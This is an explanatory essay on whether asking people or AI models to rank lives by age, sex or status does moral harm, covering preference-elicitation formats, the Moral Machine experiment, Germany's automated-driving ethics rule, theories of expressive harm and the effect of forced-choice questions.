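# Whether asking people or AI models to rank lives by age, sex or status does moral harm

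## How people are asked to rank lives

Surveys sometimes ask people whose life should come first when it is impossible to save everyone. The scenario might be a hospital with one kidney and sixteen patients who need it, a health service that can pay for a treatment that helps children or one that helps adults, or a driverless car with failed brakes that will hit either a boy or an old man. Psychologists and health economists have asked the public such questions since at least the early 1990s, usually describing the candidates by age, sex, health, habits or social position. Artificial intelligence researchers later asked them too, first to learn how people want machines to choose and then to see how AI models choose.

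Critics say that asking people or AI models to rank lives by age, sex or status does harm whatever anyone does with the answers, because it treats these traits as reasons to value one life above another and makes ranking by them seem normal. Defenders say that asking reveals bias, informs choices that somebody has to make anyway, and changes nobody's mind.

Asking people or models to rank lives is a form of preference elicitation, which means getting them to reveal what they prefer by ranking, rating or choosing between options. Some of the traits in these surveys are protected characteristics, meaning traits on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The list varies by country and setting. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* names nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Like most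 such laws, it leaves out social status. It also leaves out physical fitness, although an impairment counts as a disability if it has a substantial and long-term effect on someone's daily life. Age has weaker protection than the other characteristics. Someone who treats a person worse because of age can defend the treatment as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but the Act allows no such general defence for direct discrimination by race or sex. A researcher who asks people to choose between a man and a woman, then an executive and a homeless person, then a child and a pensioner is therefore asking about a protected trait, an unprotected one and a partly protected one, probably without noticing the difference.

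### Four formats

The simplest way to have people rank lives is to describe a group of patients, such as sixteen people who need a kidney, and ask respondents to put them in order of priority. *Prioritizing Patients for Surgery* (Furnham, Petrides and Callahan, 2011) lists fourteen earlier studies of how lay people set priorities, many of which used rankings. For their own study, the researchers invented a hospital, Dampshire County, with one kidney available and sixteen women on its waiting list who differed in marital status, income, smoking and history of mental illness. They had 114 participants rate each woman's priority on a seven-point scale instead of ranking the women, because putting sixteen people in order is hard and because ranks depend on one another, so moving one patient up means moving another down.

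In a forced choice, the respondent sees two candidates and must pick one. *Patient A is a woman who smokes every day. Patient B is a man who has never smoked and is overweight. Who should get the kidney first?* Keh, Wong and colleagues gave 99 Britons and Singaporeans sixty such pairs, made up from thirty imaginary patients. Some researchers add an equality option, which lets respondents answer "treat them equally", and others soften the choice in different ways. *Physician preparedness for resource allocation decisions under pandemic conditions*, a survey from April 2020, asked Canadian physicians which of two patients should have a ventilator and gave them a five-point scale with "unsure" in the middle.

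In conjoint analysis, researchers vary several traits at once across many choices and estimate statistically how much each trait affects the answers. For example, they might ask: *The car can hit an elderly woman who is crossing on green or a boy who is crossing on red. What should it do?* One answer doesn't show whether the respondent was thinking about age, sex or the traffic light, but researchers can separate these effects using thousands of answers to questions that combine the traits at random. Because conjoint analysis is a way of composing the options, researchers often use it together with forced choice, which restricts the reply.

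In a person trade-off, respondents judge how many lives, or health gains, of one kind equal a given number of another. A researcher might ask: *Program A gives two more years of life to 100 ten-year-olds. Program B costs the same and gives two more years to 100 forty-year-olds. Which should the government fund?* If the respondent picks the children, the researcher reduces the number of children and asks again, until the respondent has no preference between the programs. Someone who reaches that point at 50 children and 100 adults has valued two more years for a child twice as highly as two more years for an adult.

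*Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* (Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) describes an Australian study on this plan, which compared thirteen young ages, from one month to 24 years, with adults of 40 or 55. Agencies that decide which treatments to fund usually value a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by a score for health) the same whoever gets it, and the researchers wanted to know whether the public agrees. Respondents cared about the kind of gain as well as the age. According to *A qualitative study to understand public views*, a companion to the survey, they gave more weight to preventing pain in children of every age than in adults. But for children of two and under they gave less weight to preventing mental health problems, apparently because they found it hard to imagine a baby having one.

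The person trade-off is the most explicit of the four formats because it yields an exchange rate between kinds of people. Its results would also be the easiest for a funding agency to use.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab planned the research with two psychologists, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon, and Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza built the site and collected the data. *The Moral Machine Experiment*, which reported the results in 2018, argues that the public had to be asked because driverless cars will sometimes face crashes in which someone must die, somebody has to decide beforehand what the car will do, and a rule that ethicists admire is useless if citizens dislike it so much that they refuse the cars.

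A visitor to the site saw a drawing of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. One group of characters would die if the car stayed on course, and another would die if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, from a set of twenty characters that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a male and a female executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

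Each session presented thirteen dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested six differences between the characters, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against less fit, and higher against lower social status. Each dilemma also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group. These nine dimensions allowed about 26 million possible dilemmas. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) puts the number of participants at 2.3 million.

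Awad and colleagues reported each preference as the probability that respondents spared characters with a trait minus the probability that they spared characters with the opposite trait, averaged over everything else that varied. Suppose a hundred respondents each see one young person and one old person in the path of the car, and one of the two is jaywalking. The jaywalker is old in fifty of the dilemmas, and respondents spare the young person in 45 of them. The jaywalker is young in the other fifty, and respondents spare the young person in 30 of them. Respondents therefore spare the young person in 75 dilemmas and the old person in 25, so the effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

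The same hundred answers also show the effect of obeying the law. The law-abiding person survives 45 times in the first fifty dilemmas and 20 times in the second, for a total of 65 against 35. The difference, divided by the hundred answers, is 0.30. Zero would mean that the trait made no difference, and 1 would mean that visitors always spared the person who had it.

The strongest preferences in the real data were for humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). Each figure is the difference between the probabilities of sparing one side and the other. Visitors had to spare one side, so the two probabilities add up to one, and a difference of 0.49 means that the younger side survived in roughly three dilemmas out of four, not that 49% of people favor the young. The table applies the same conversion to the differences that Paulo and colleagues list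 for the four personal traits.

| Side that visitors spared more often | Difference in probability | Approximate split in 100 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75 to 25 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68 to 32 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58 to 42 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56 to 44 |

Among single characters, visitors most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The humans they spared least often were the criminal, the two elderly characters and the homeless person.

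In the supplement to their Moral Machine paper, Awad and colleagues call the status dimension "social value". They put homeless people and criminals at the bottom of it, and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. For the published figure, they narrowed the comparison to executives against homeless people. They add in a footnote to the label, "We do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others". The preference for higher-status people does not carry over to every setting. In four of the studies that Furnham and colleagues list, participants favored poor candidates over rich ones. Furnham and colleagues expected the same result in their own study because the rich can pay for private treatment, and they found it for the kidney. Being poor is not the same as being homeless, but these results still make it rash to conclude from the Moral Machine that people simply value the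 rich more.

Preferences also varied by country. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan than in one made up largely of Latin American countries. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more strongly. The sample was self-selected, and most of those who filled in the optional survey about themselves were men in their twenties and thirties with some college education. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the census on age, sex, income and education, and the direction and order of almost all the effects stayed the same. Reweighting on those four traits cannot correct for other differences between people who chose to visit the website and those who did not.

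### The German rule

While the Moral Machine was collecting answers, the German transport ministry had a fourteen-member commission working on the same problem. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and a Catholic bishop. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set out twenty rules in its report. The ninth strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" in an unavoidable accident, naming age, gender and physical or mental constitution. That list covers three of the four traits in the table. It omits social status, though it would be strange to read the general wording as excluding it.

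Under the same rule, victims may not be offset against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two clauses look hard to reconcile, but a member of the commission defended the combination in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich. The member argued that such a program lowers casualties in general, without the victims being known or sorted into classes beforehand. On that view, counting people is tolerable because it ignores their individual characteristics.

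Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the ninth rule clashes with the public's preference for sparing children. They do not conclude that Germany should give way to that preference, but they warn that a government which refuses children special treatment will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices one. Germany kept to the rule in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which requires that a car facing an unavoidable choice between human lives give no weight to personal characteristics. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022; Lütge had sat on the commission) points out that the law does not define these characteristics, which leaves it unclear whether jaywalking is one. The law also does not expressly forbid a car to consider the number of people at risk, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide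 by the law firm CMS.

### Asking, answering, publishing, acting

The German rule applies to whoever programs the car. It doesn't stop a researcher from asking a website's visitors which of two pedestrians should die. People arguing about ranking lives often overlook this difference, so it helps to distinguish four acts: asking the question, answering it, publishing the answers, and acting on them.

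Asking people to rank lives, answering, publishing the answers and acting on them are separate steps, and each can happen without the next. A researcher can ask about an executive and a homeless man, and the respondent can decline to answer. A health agency can collect answers without publishing them, or publish them and still value a year of life equally for every patient. A hospital can also put older patients last without consulting anyone.

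Critics who say that the question itself does harm object to the asking, whatever is done with the answers. Someone who fears that carmakers will program cars to spare executives is objecting to acting on the answers, and German law already addresses that fear without restricting surveys. The footnote in the Moral Machine paper is also about acting on the answers, and it denies any suggestion that cars should discriminate by the traits on the site. A critic can accept this and still think it was wrong to draw the homeless man and the executive side by side and ask people to choose between them.

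In practice, though, asking the question, answering it and publishing the results tend to happen together. Visitors who finished their thirteen dilemmas on the Moral Machine immediately saw which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with those of other users. If they left the site thinking differently about old or homeless people, any of the three steps could have been the cause.

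## Ways a question could wrong someone

Some critics would object to the Moral Machine even if it changed nobody's view of old or homeless people and no carmaker ever looked at the results. Whether their objection is justified depends on what they mean by "harm", which can refer to at least five complaints that have different victims and need different evidence.

### Five complaints

In the ordinary sense, harming someone means leaving that particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been. A survey harms a retired bus driver in this way if a hospital uses the results to move older patients down its ventilator list, and he dies waiting when he would have lived had nobody run the survey. Normalization, the shift by which a practice comes to seem more common or more acceptable, would cause the same kind of harm less directly. Whether surveys cause normalization has to be settled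 by evidence, not by arguments about what their questions mean.

An act can also wrong people without leaving them worse off. A man who secretly reads his neighbor's diary and never mentions it has changed nothing in her life, but he has violated her right to keep it private. The person wronged is whoever holds the right. Surveys about ranking lives rarely seem to violate a right of this sort, because the people being ranked are imaginary. If the Moral Machine had shown a photograph of a real homeless man without his permission, he could object. But it showed drawings, which have no rights, so a critic has to explain how showing them wrongs actual homeless people.

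The usual explanation is expressive harm, which is a wrong rather than a harm in the ordinary sense. The wrong lies in the attitude that an act expresses, such as that some people count for less, and the victim is the person at whom that attitude is aimed. It needs no material effect. Koppelman (2001), in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, gives an example involving Thurgood Marshall, the first black justice of the US Supreme Court. Some tourists wandered into the justices' private elevator, found a lone black man there and asked him for the first floor. Marshall pretended to operate the automatic elevator and held the door for them. He lost nothing by it and enjoyed telling the story afterwards. Koppelman thinks the tourists still insulted Marshall, and therefore wronged him, because otherwise they would have had no reason to feel embarrassed.

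A fourth complaint concerns the respondent's character. A visitor who spends ten minutes deciding which strangers to run over might become a little more inclined to judge people by their usefulness. This would harm the visitor by making him a slightly worse person, even if he never acted on the habit. A stricter critic would say that choosing to save an executive over a homeless man because of their status is already callous, like laughing at a cruel joke, even if it doesn't change the visitor. But an adult who takes part voluntarily has accepted some risk to his own character, whereas homeless people have not agreed to anything.

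Complicity means sharing in a wrong that somebody else commits. A lookout shares the blame for a burglary even if the burglars would have succeeded without him. Researchers would share blame in the same way if they gave a carmaker their rankings knowing that it would program its cars to spare executives. Each visitor who had answered the dilemmas would also share the blame, though only very slightly. The victim would be the pedestrian the car hit.

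Complicity requires someone to act on the answers, and ordinary harm requires some effect, so neither can support the claim that asking people to rank lives is wrong regardless of the consequences. Expressive harm could support that claim. The stricter complaint about character could too, but only if choosing by status shows contempt for somebody, which is again a claim about expressive harm.

### What an act expresses

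The theory of expressive harm grew out of a dispute about an electoral map in North Carolina. After the 1990 census gave the state a twelfth seat in Congress, its legislature drew a contorted majority-black district, District 12. Opponents sued, and in *Shaw v. Reno* (1993) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a state needs an exceptionally strong justification for a district so oddly shaped that only race could explain it.

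The ruling was puzzling because nobody seemed to have lost anything. Pildes and Niemi (1993), in *Expressive Harms, "Bizarre Districts," and Voting Rights*, point out that white residents made up 76% of the state's population and were still a majority in ten of the twelve districts. The map's opponents did not allege that it had weakened anyone's vote. The Court also did not object to strange shapes in themselves, or to legislators taking some account of race.

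Pildes and Niemi therefore looked for a different kind of injury, which "results from the ideas or attitudes expressed through a governmental action" and not from its tangible consequences. On their reading, legislators may weigh race with other considerations, such as geography and the interests of local communities, but a district as bizarre as District 12 gives the impression that race has overridden all the others. They call this value reductionism, and say they want to understand the decision, not praise it.

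A critic of the Moral Machine could borrow this idea. Asking whether to save an executive or a homeless man, with everything else equal, reduces the value of two lives to one dimension. A conjoint analysis in which status is one of nine varying factors does so less blatantly. But Pildes and Niemi say that the injury does not fall on particular individuals, because it consists in the disruption of public understandings about which values should govern a decision. On this view, a homeless man could complain about the survey as a member of the public, but he would have no greater complaint than the executive.

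Anderson and Pildes (2000) write in *Expressive Theories of Law* that a person suffers expressive harm when "treated according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her". Their example is a lawn covered in beer bottles. If the wind knocked over the neighbors' trash can and blew the bottles there, the owner only has a mess to clear up. If the neighbors tossed them there without a thought, the owner has also suffered an expressive harm, because the neighbors showed that they didn't care about the owner's interests. If they dumped the bottles conspicuously to declare themselves enemies, they have communicated their attitude as well as expressed it.

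Anderson and Pildes argue that an act expresses an attitude mainly through the reason for which someone does it. They compare three people. The first stays away from a mother in the hospital to avoid infecting her, the second stays away to avoid an unpleasant afternoon, and the third gives up television because it is unpleasant. The first two do the same thing and the last two have the same goal, but only the second acts callously, by treating an unpleasant afternoon as a reason not to visit a mother in the hospital. By the same logic, nobody can tell whether a survey is contemptuous from its wording alone, because two researchers might ask identical questions for very different reasons.

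However, a good reason is not a complete defense. In an example from Anderson and Pildes, a white driver arrives at a hotel, mistakes a black businessman near the entrance for the valet and hands him his keys, without noticing the man's suit and briefcase. The driver meant no offense but insulted the businessman anyway. They think the meaning of an act is public and depends on how the act fits a community's history and other practices. The agent, the recipient and even the public can be wrong about that meaning, as when American offices took it for granted that men could compliment female colleagues on their looks. But it has to be a meaning that people would recognize if they examined their own practices closely enough.

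They also distinguish expressing an attitude from professing it, which means claiming to have it. A government that put up signs at public restrooms saying Jews were welcome would be professing welcome, but might well be expressing unease. The same distinction applies to the footnote in which Awad and colleagues disclaim any such ranking of people. The footnote is evidence of what they intended, but it cannot by itself determine what the site expressed, just as the man at the hotel could not undo the insult by saying he respected everyone.

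On this theory, usefulness does not excuse a survey that expresses contempt. Anderson and Pildes refuse to add expressive and other harms on one scale. They compare principles about attitudes to rules of grammar, which constrain what people say without giving them anything to maximize. A health economist therefore could not defend an insulting survey by counting the years of life its results would save. She could still cite those years as evidence that the survey isn't insulting, since Anderson and Pildes also hold that people fail to respect others when they ignore how their acts affect them.

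Hellman (2008), in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, applies a similar idea to distinctions between people. Nobody minds that states refuse driving licenses to children under 16, but people do object when a company avoids hiring women between 20 and 40. Hellman argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans any of the people it affects, and that neither prejudice, stereotyping nor departure from merit fully explains the difference between such cases. On this account, to demean someone is to express denigration from a position of power, and whether a distinction does so depends partly on the history of the trait involved.

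This reliance on history is a weakness. Times Higher Education's review of *When is Discrimination Wrong?* describes an imaginary admissions officer who favors applicants whose names begin with A and rejects others, such as David and Denise. On Hellman's view, the officer does not demean them, because the practice is too isolated to have any social "traction". The reviewer objects that people invent new divisions easily and that these can soon turn cruel. That worry applies to surveys, which can compare groups that nobody had thought of ranking before. Hellman's theory offers little basis for objecting to such a question until it has begun to do harm.

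### Do meanings matter apart from effects?

Adler (2000) argues in *Expressive theories of law* that expressive theories are not persuasive. Anderson and Pildes replied in an article with the same main title. Adler defines expressive theories as those on which the meaning of an official act bears on whether the act is right. A utilitarian who wants the government to announce something because the announcement will please people does not hold such a theory, because only the pleasure matters to them.

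As Koppelman summarizes the main argument, Adler starts with the satisfaction of preferences and adds other moral considerations one at a time: better accounts of good consequences, then duties and rights, then political principles. He never finds that he needs to add a law's meaning as a separate consideration. A law that stigmatizes a group may damage its members' self-respect, lower their social standing or cut them off from good things in life. These are effects, and they may not occur, for instance if nobody is listening to the officials. Adler accepts that judges might reasonably look at what a law expresses, but only as a convenient sign of the damage it is likely to do. Applied to surveys, his argument implies that a survey wrongs homeless people only if it has bad effects on them or somebody violates their rights, and that calling it demeaning does not identify a separate wrong.

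Koppelman replies with a story about King Rex, who stamps the official papers of his black and Jewish subjects in red, fines them for walking in the park and issues proclamations about their inferiority. Everyone else in the kingdom thinks Rex is an idiot. A private fund pays the fines, and nobody's self-esteem suffers. Koppelman thinks Rex's victims still have a complaint and that Adler has left something off his list. Rousseau and Hegel thought people have a deep need for others to recognize their worth. An insult denies them that recognition, which wrongs them whether or not any consequences follow. An insult from the state is worse because, on this view, securing recognition for everyone is a large part of what a state is for. Koppelman says he is describing this tradition, not defending it.

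Rex is an imperfect example because he also fines people for walking in the park, and Adler could say that fining them violates their rights regardless of what it expresses. The tourists in the elevator are a clearer example, since they did nothing to Marshall except insult him. But if Marshall had a right not to be insulted, Adler can add that right to his list, and Koppelman accepts that recognition could be treated as a minor amendment to Adler's scheme. This dispute therefore matters little for surveys. Both sides can agree that insults wrong people, which leaves open whether asking someone to rank lives is an insult.

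In his later reply, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler says that he and his opponents had been arguing about different things. He explains that he was criticizing only theories about linguistic meaning, whereas Anderson and Pildes are concerned with attitudes that people can show without saying anything, as a shoplifter's furtive glances show an intention to steal. Adler's criticism therefore applies to objections based only on a survey question's wording. To object on Anderson and Pildes's grounds, a critic has to look beyond the wording at who is asking, why, and in what society.

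### The argument against asking

The critics' reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Someone who asks whether to save a person with a certain trait or a person without it presents that trait as a possible ground for ranking lives.
2. Presenting a trait in this way expresses the view that lives differ in worth, or leads people to believe it.
3. Expressing that view, or leading people to believe it, wrongs those whom respondents rank low.
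4. Therefore asking wrongs those people, whatever anyone does with the answers.

Premise 1 is true of some questions and not others. A "possible ground" could be one that some people in fact use, or one that a decent person might use. Someone who asks whether doctors favor younger patients means the first sense and suggests nothing about whether they should. The Moral Machine asked what the car *should* do, which points to the second, and its forced choice kept visitors from replying that status was irrelevant. An equality option lets respondents give that reply. The researcher still raises the trait, but presents its relevance as open to dispute.

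A question can insult someone without asserting anything. If the man at the hotel had kept his keys and asked the black businessman "Are you the valet?", the insult would have been the same. The obvious objection to premise 2, that asking is not asserting, therefore shows only that some questions are innocent. A doctor who asks a patient about suicidal thoughts isn't recommending suicide. Adler makes a similar point about the words "pass the salt", which are a request and need not express any belief.

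A better objection is that ranking people for rescue is not the same as ranking their worth. A nurse who treats a heart attack before a broken wrist doesn't think less of the second patient. Someone who would save a child before a pensioner may think that the two lives are equally valuable, but that the pensioner has already had many of the years the child stands to lose. So premise 2 is doubtful for age, though more plausible for status. One could save a doctor for the sake of her patients, but it is hard to think of a reason to save an executive over a homeless man except that the executive matters more or is more useful, and homeless people may reasonably find the second reason no less insulting than the first.

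The second half of premise 2, about leading people to believe that lives differ in worth, is a claim about effects. Adler would not object to it in principle. Whether to accept it depends on the evidence about respondents and readers, and a critic who relies on it can no longer say that the question is wrong in itself.

Premise 2 also assumes that the survey expresses somebody's attitude. It is easy to say whose when one person runs the survey. For groups, Anderson and Pildes propose that a group has an attitude if its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body. The members of a neighborhood association may all dislike one resident but agree to keep their dislikes out of its business, in which case the association doesn't dislike him. On this account, a survey expresses the reasons on which the research team has agreed to act. A university that approves the project commits itself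 only to the view that the research is permissible. A company that runs the same survey to attract visitors to its website expresses a different attitude, because it treats the deaths of strangers as entertainment. Koppelman notices a gap in the theory, which is that neighbors can carelessly litter a lawn without having jointly committed themselves to carelessness. Similarly, researchers who add a homeless man to a list of characters because they need someone at the bottom haven't agreed to despise the homeless, so any insult has to come from the public meaning of what they did.

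If the researchers' intentions decided what the site expressed, Awad and colleagues' footnote would nearly settle the matter in their favor. The site's public meaning may favor them too, because most people know that pollsters ask about opinions they don't share. For example, people don't usually assume that a pollster who asks whether women should stay at home is a misogynist. This convention probably protects a plain questionnaire better than a website that ends like a personality quiz, by telling visitors which character they sacrificed most.

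Premise 3 has a timing problem, because nobody knows whom respondents will rank low until they answer. In several of the studies that Furnham and colleagues list, participants put poor patients ahead of rich ones, which a researcher could not have been sure of when writing the question. If the victims are the people ranked lowest, the wrong comes from the answers rather than the question.

A critic could reply, with Hellman, that the question wrongs groups whom people already hold in contempt, because asking whether they matter less treats an old insult as an open question. This is more promising than saying that the question wrongs everyone whose trait it compares. Everybody has an age, and a question about age that wronged everyone equally would hardly single anyone out as inferior. The narrower argument covers homeless people, disabled people and racial minorities fairly well, but it barely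 applies to the executive. It is unclear what it implies about old people, whom many societies both honor and neglect.

### Four surveys

If a student puts a copy of the Moral Machine online and no one ever opens it, the page has no effects, no respondents whose characters could suffer, and no one else's wrong for the student to share in. Anderson and Pildes hold that people can express an attitude without communicating it, so if the student wrote the page out of contempt for homeless people, it does express contempt. But King Rex's subjects knew what was stamped on their papers, while no one else has seen the student's page. It is more like an insulting letter that the writer burns, which reflects badly on him, though it is hard to name anyone to whom he owes an apology. If a hundred people answer, one of them homeless, and the student then deletes the data unread, he has still asked the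 question and the homeless respondent has had to look at it. Deleting the data doesn't undo any expressive harm that caused.

The same survey, with the same drawings and wording, looks worse when a government runs it. As Koppelman points out, an insult is graver when it comes from the institution that is supposed to guarantee everyone's equal standing. A government can also act on the answers, so citizens will naturally read the question as a proposal. A homeless man who learns that the health ministry is asking the public whether people like him should be last in line for ventilators has a reason for alarm that a student's website wouldn't give him. But governments also have to decide who gets scarce treatment, and consulting the people affected can be a way of respecting them. Whether it is depends on the trait the survey asks about. A ministry can ask whether treatments for children should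 have priority over treatments for adults without suggesting that anyone is a lesser citizen, but it cannot easily avoid suggesting this when it asks about homeless people.

A researcher might run the survey with the same wording to expose discrimination. Suppose she wants to show that doctors put disabled patients last, so that hospitals will stop them. If her reason determines what the act expresses, as in the example of the mother in the hospital, she expresses concern for disabled people and does them no wrong. But she usually can't tell the doctors her purpose in advance, because they would change their answers to look fairer. The survey looks the same to them, including any disabled doctor in the sample, as it would if she approved of putting disabled patients last. Explaining the purpose afterwards removes much of the insult, but the disabled doctor will still have believed for some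 minutes that she approved. This case is still a serious problem for the general argument, which implies that the researcher wrongs the people she is trying to protect as much as someone who despises them would.

The last survey replaces age with race. *The car can hit a black man or a white man. What should it do?* The Moral Machine never asked this, and anyone who thinks questions are harmless because they assert nothing should have to explain what would have been wrong with asking it. It has the same grammar as the question about the boy and the old man, so if it is insulting and the other is not, the difference must lie in the trait. Age gives a reason for priority that is compatible with equal worth, and everyone who lives long enough is young and then old. Race gives no such reason, and people have long used it as an excuse to treat some lives as worth less than others.

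Anderson and Pildes imagine a state short of gasoline that lets drivers fill up on alternate days, assigned by race instead of by odd and even license plates because that is convenient for gas stations. Every race gets the same amount, and the state brands no one as inferior. They argue that the rule would still be unconstitutional because the state uses race too casually in a country that race has divided. Including race in a survey merely to fill out a list of traits would be open to the same criticism, even if respondents showed no racial preference.

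Adler could explain the reaction to race by saying that people have learned to expect bad effects from such questions and now dislike them on sight. The two explanations diverge if the effects are good. Suppose a team asks emergency doctors to choose between a black patient and a white one because it suspects that they discriminate and has no less offensive way to find out. A white supremacist who wants support for a ranking could ask the same question. Adler can distinguish the two cases by their likely effects. Anderson and Pildes can distinguish them even if neither survey has any effect, because the team is asking on behalf of the black patient and the white supremacist is asking against him.

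## What forced-choice questions say and produce

Respondents rarely know why a researcher is asking a question, so they infer what the researcher considers relevant from the question and the answers on offer. A guest who is asked "Tea or coffee?" assumes that either is fine and that nothing else is on offer. Similarly, someone who reads "Should the car hit the executive or the homeless man?" infers that either answer is acceptable and that social status is relevant to the choice, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention it.

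The Moral Machine had to show such differences in small drawings. *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, a magazine article about the project, describes the homeless character as a bearded, hunched man in patched clothes, and the executive as a brisk walker with a briefcase. Visitors could hardly do the task without noticing these signs of status, even if they had never wondered whether status made anyone more worth saving.

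Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that people forced to choose "latch onto" whatever features they see, because they need some way to tell the options apart. The Moral Machine site makes fitness, homelessness and profession stand out and leaves out almost everything else a person might reason from. She concludes that it "suggests and even advocates for the moral relevance of those features". In her view, the site isn't neutral even if visitors were already biased, because it invites them to express that bias.

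Jaques criticizes the status characters most strongly. She asks why a businessperson should count for more than a teacher, and points out that many homeless people are combat veterans. The label "criminal" covers both someone convicted of using marijuana and a neo-Nazi mass shooter, and the label "doctor" covers Larry Nassar, who molested hundreds of young gymnasts. So even a visitor who thought cars should spare the most valuable people would learn nothing useful from the labels, and would have to choose arbitrarily or from prejudice.

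"Suggests" is easier to defend than "advocates", since people often ask about opinions they don't share. Jaques also exaggerates when she says visitors had basically nothing else to go on. Every dilemma varied at least two things, so a visitor who thought status irrelevant could decide based on whether the car had to swerve. But the visitor had to think of this strategy and stick to it, and had no way to say in the dilemmas that status was irrelevant.

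How strongly a question suggests that a trait matters also depends on the audience. Di Fabio, who chaired the German ethics commission, told the magazine that Germans are very sensitive to such discussions because of "a dark past that has divided people up and sorted them out". Germans may therefore see a selection in a drawing that people elsewhere see as a puzzle. This fits Anderson and Pildes's view that the meaning of an act depends on a community's history.

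### One crash or every crash

Jaques's main complaint about the site, ahead of its choice of traits, is that it asks what to do in one crash, when whoever programs a car decides what thousands of cars will do in every such crash. In her words, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A visitor might choose without much hesitation to save a baby over an old man, but Jaques asks what a supermarket parking lot would be like if every car followed that rule. Cars would swerve around children and into elderly people, so children could run about safely but the elderly would soon have to stop going to the shops. Similarly, a rule of hitting jaywalkers first would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

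The parking lot example is vivid but unrealistic, because cars there move slowly and can usually brake. If unavoidable choices are as rare as most engineers expect, the rule would put old people in very little extra danger, though they could still resent living under it. Jaques's more practical point is that thinking about policy brings up options the site excludes, such as guardrails, better crosswalks and clearer sightlines. She isn't against asking the public, and hopes to build an equally entertaining website about these wider questions.

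Human-rights law supports a related objection. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and forbids discrimination in securing that right by sex, race, social origin, property or "other status". Because the list is open-ended, a homeless man has a better claim under the Convention than under Britain's Equality Act. If a country programmed its cars always to hit the older of two pedestrians, it could not defend the rule by showing that most citizens preferred it, because such rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. A carmaker that relied on public preference in a negligence case might also fail. The UK Supreme Court said in 2014 that courts apply the reasonable-person standard themselves, so nobody can prove what a reasonable person would have done by calling ordinary people as witnesses. Presumably, nobody could prove it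 with forty million survey responses either.

These are strong reasons not to program a car to follow the Moral Machine's results, but they are not objections to asking the questions.

### A third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the Moral Machine's results depended on the lack of an option to treat lives equally. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two questionnaires about how to program self-driving cars. Each asked about eight traits and circumstances, one at a time. In the forced version, 1,129 people had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other 1,223 had a third option, which in this example was to treat the lives of men and women equally.

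When people had to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. The pattern for age was similar but weaker. In the forced version, 96.1% saved children over elderly people, while in the other version 77.3% chose equal treatment and 22.2% still saved the children. Because people were randomly assigned to a questionnaire, the gap comes from the available answers and not from any difference between the two groups.

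These figures also bear on Jaques's complaint about policy. Both questionnaires asked how cars should be *programmed*, and almost everyone in the forced version still put children first. So mentioning a policy wasn't enough to change people's answers, though Jaques could say that respondents also needed to imagine the parking lot.

In another study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars the authorities should allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended on people's age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. This was also a forced choice, and because the second car combined all three traits, someone who wanted cars to favor children but not executives had to accept both preferences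 or reject both.

### A hundred respondents

A large majority can save the women even when nearly everyone wants equal treatment. Suppose 98 out of a hundred people think gender should make no difference, and two think women should come first. A researcher makes each of them choose between saving a man and saving a woman, with no third option. If the 98 toss coins, about 49 of them save the woman. Adding the two who put women first makes the split about 51 to 49, so the researcher finds almost no preference for women.

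But people don't usually toss coins. Perhaps 86 of the 98 vaguely remember that women go first into lifeboats and say "the woman, I suppose", while 12 say the man. The woman now survives 88 times out of a hundred, close to the figure in the forced questionnaire. On the scale that Awad and colleagues used, the effect is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, which looks like an overwhelming preference for women even though 98 of the hundred still think that gender shouldn't matter.

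Visitors to the Moral Machine had other things to decide by, so the effect there was smaller. Suppose 88 of the 98 decide by whether the car has to swerve. The site varied this at random, so they save 44 women and 44 men. The other ten use gender to break the tie and save the woman, and the two who believe in saving women over men also save her. That makes 56 women and 44 men, a difference of 0.12, which is the figure Awad and colleagues published.

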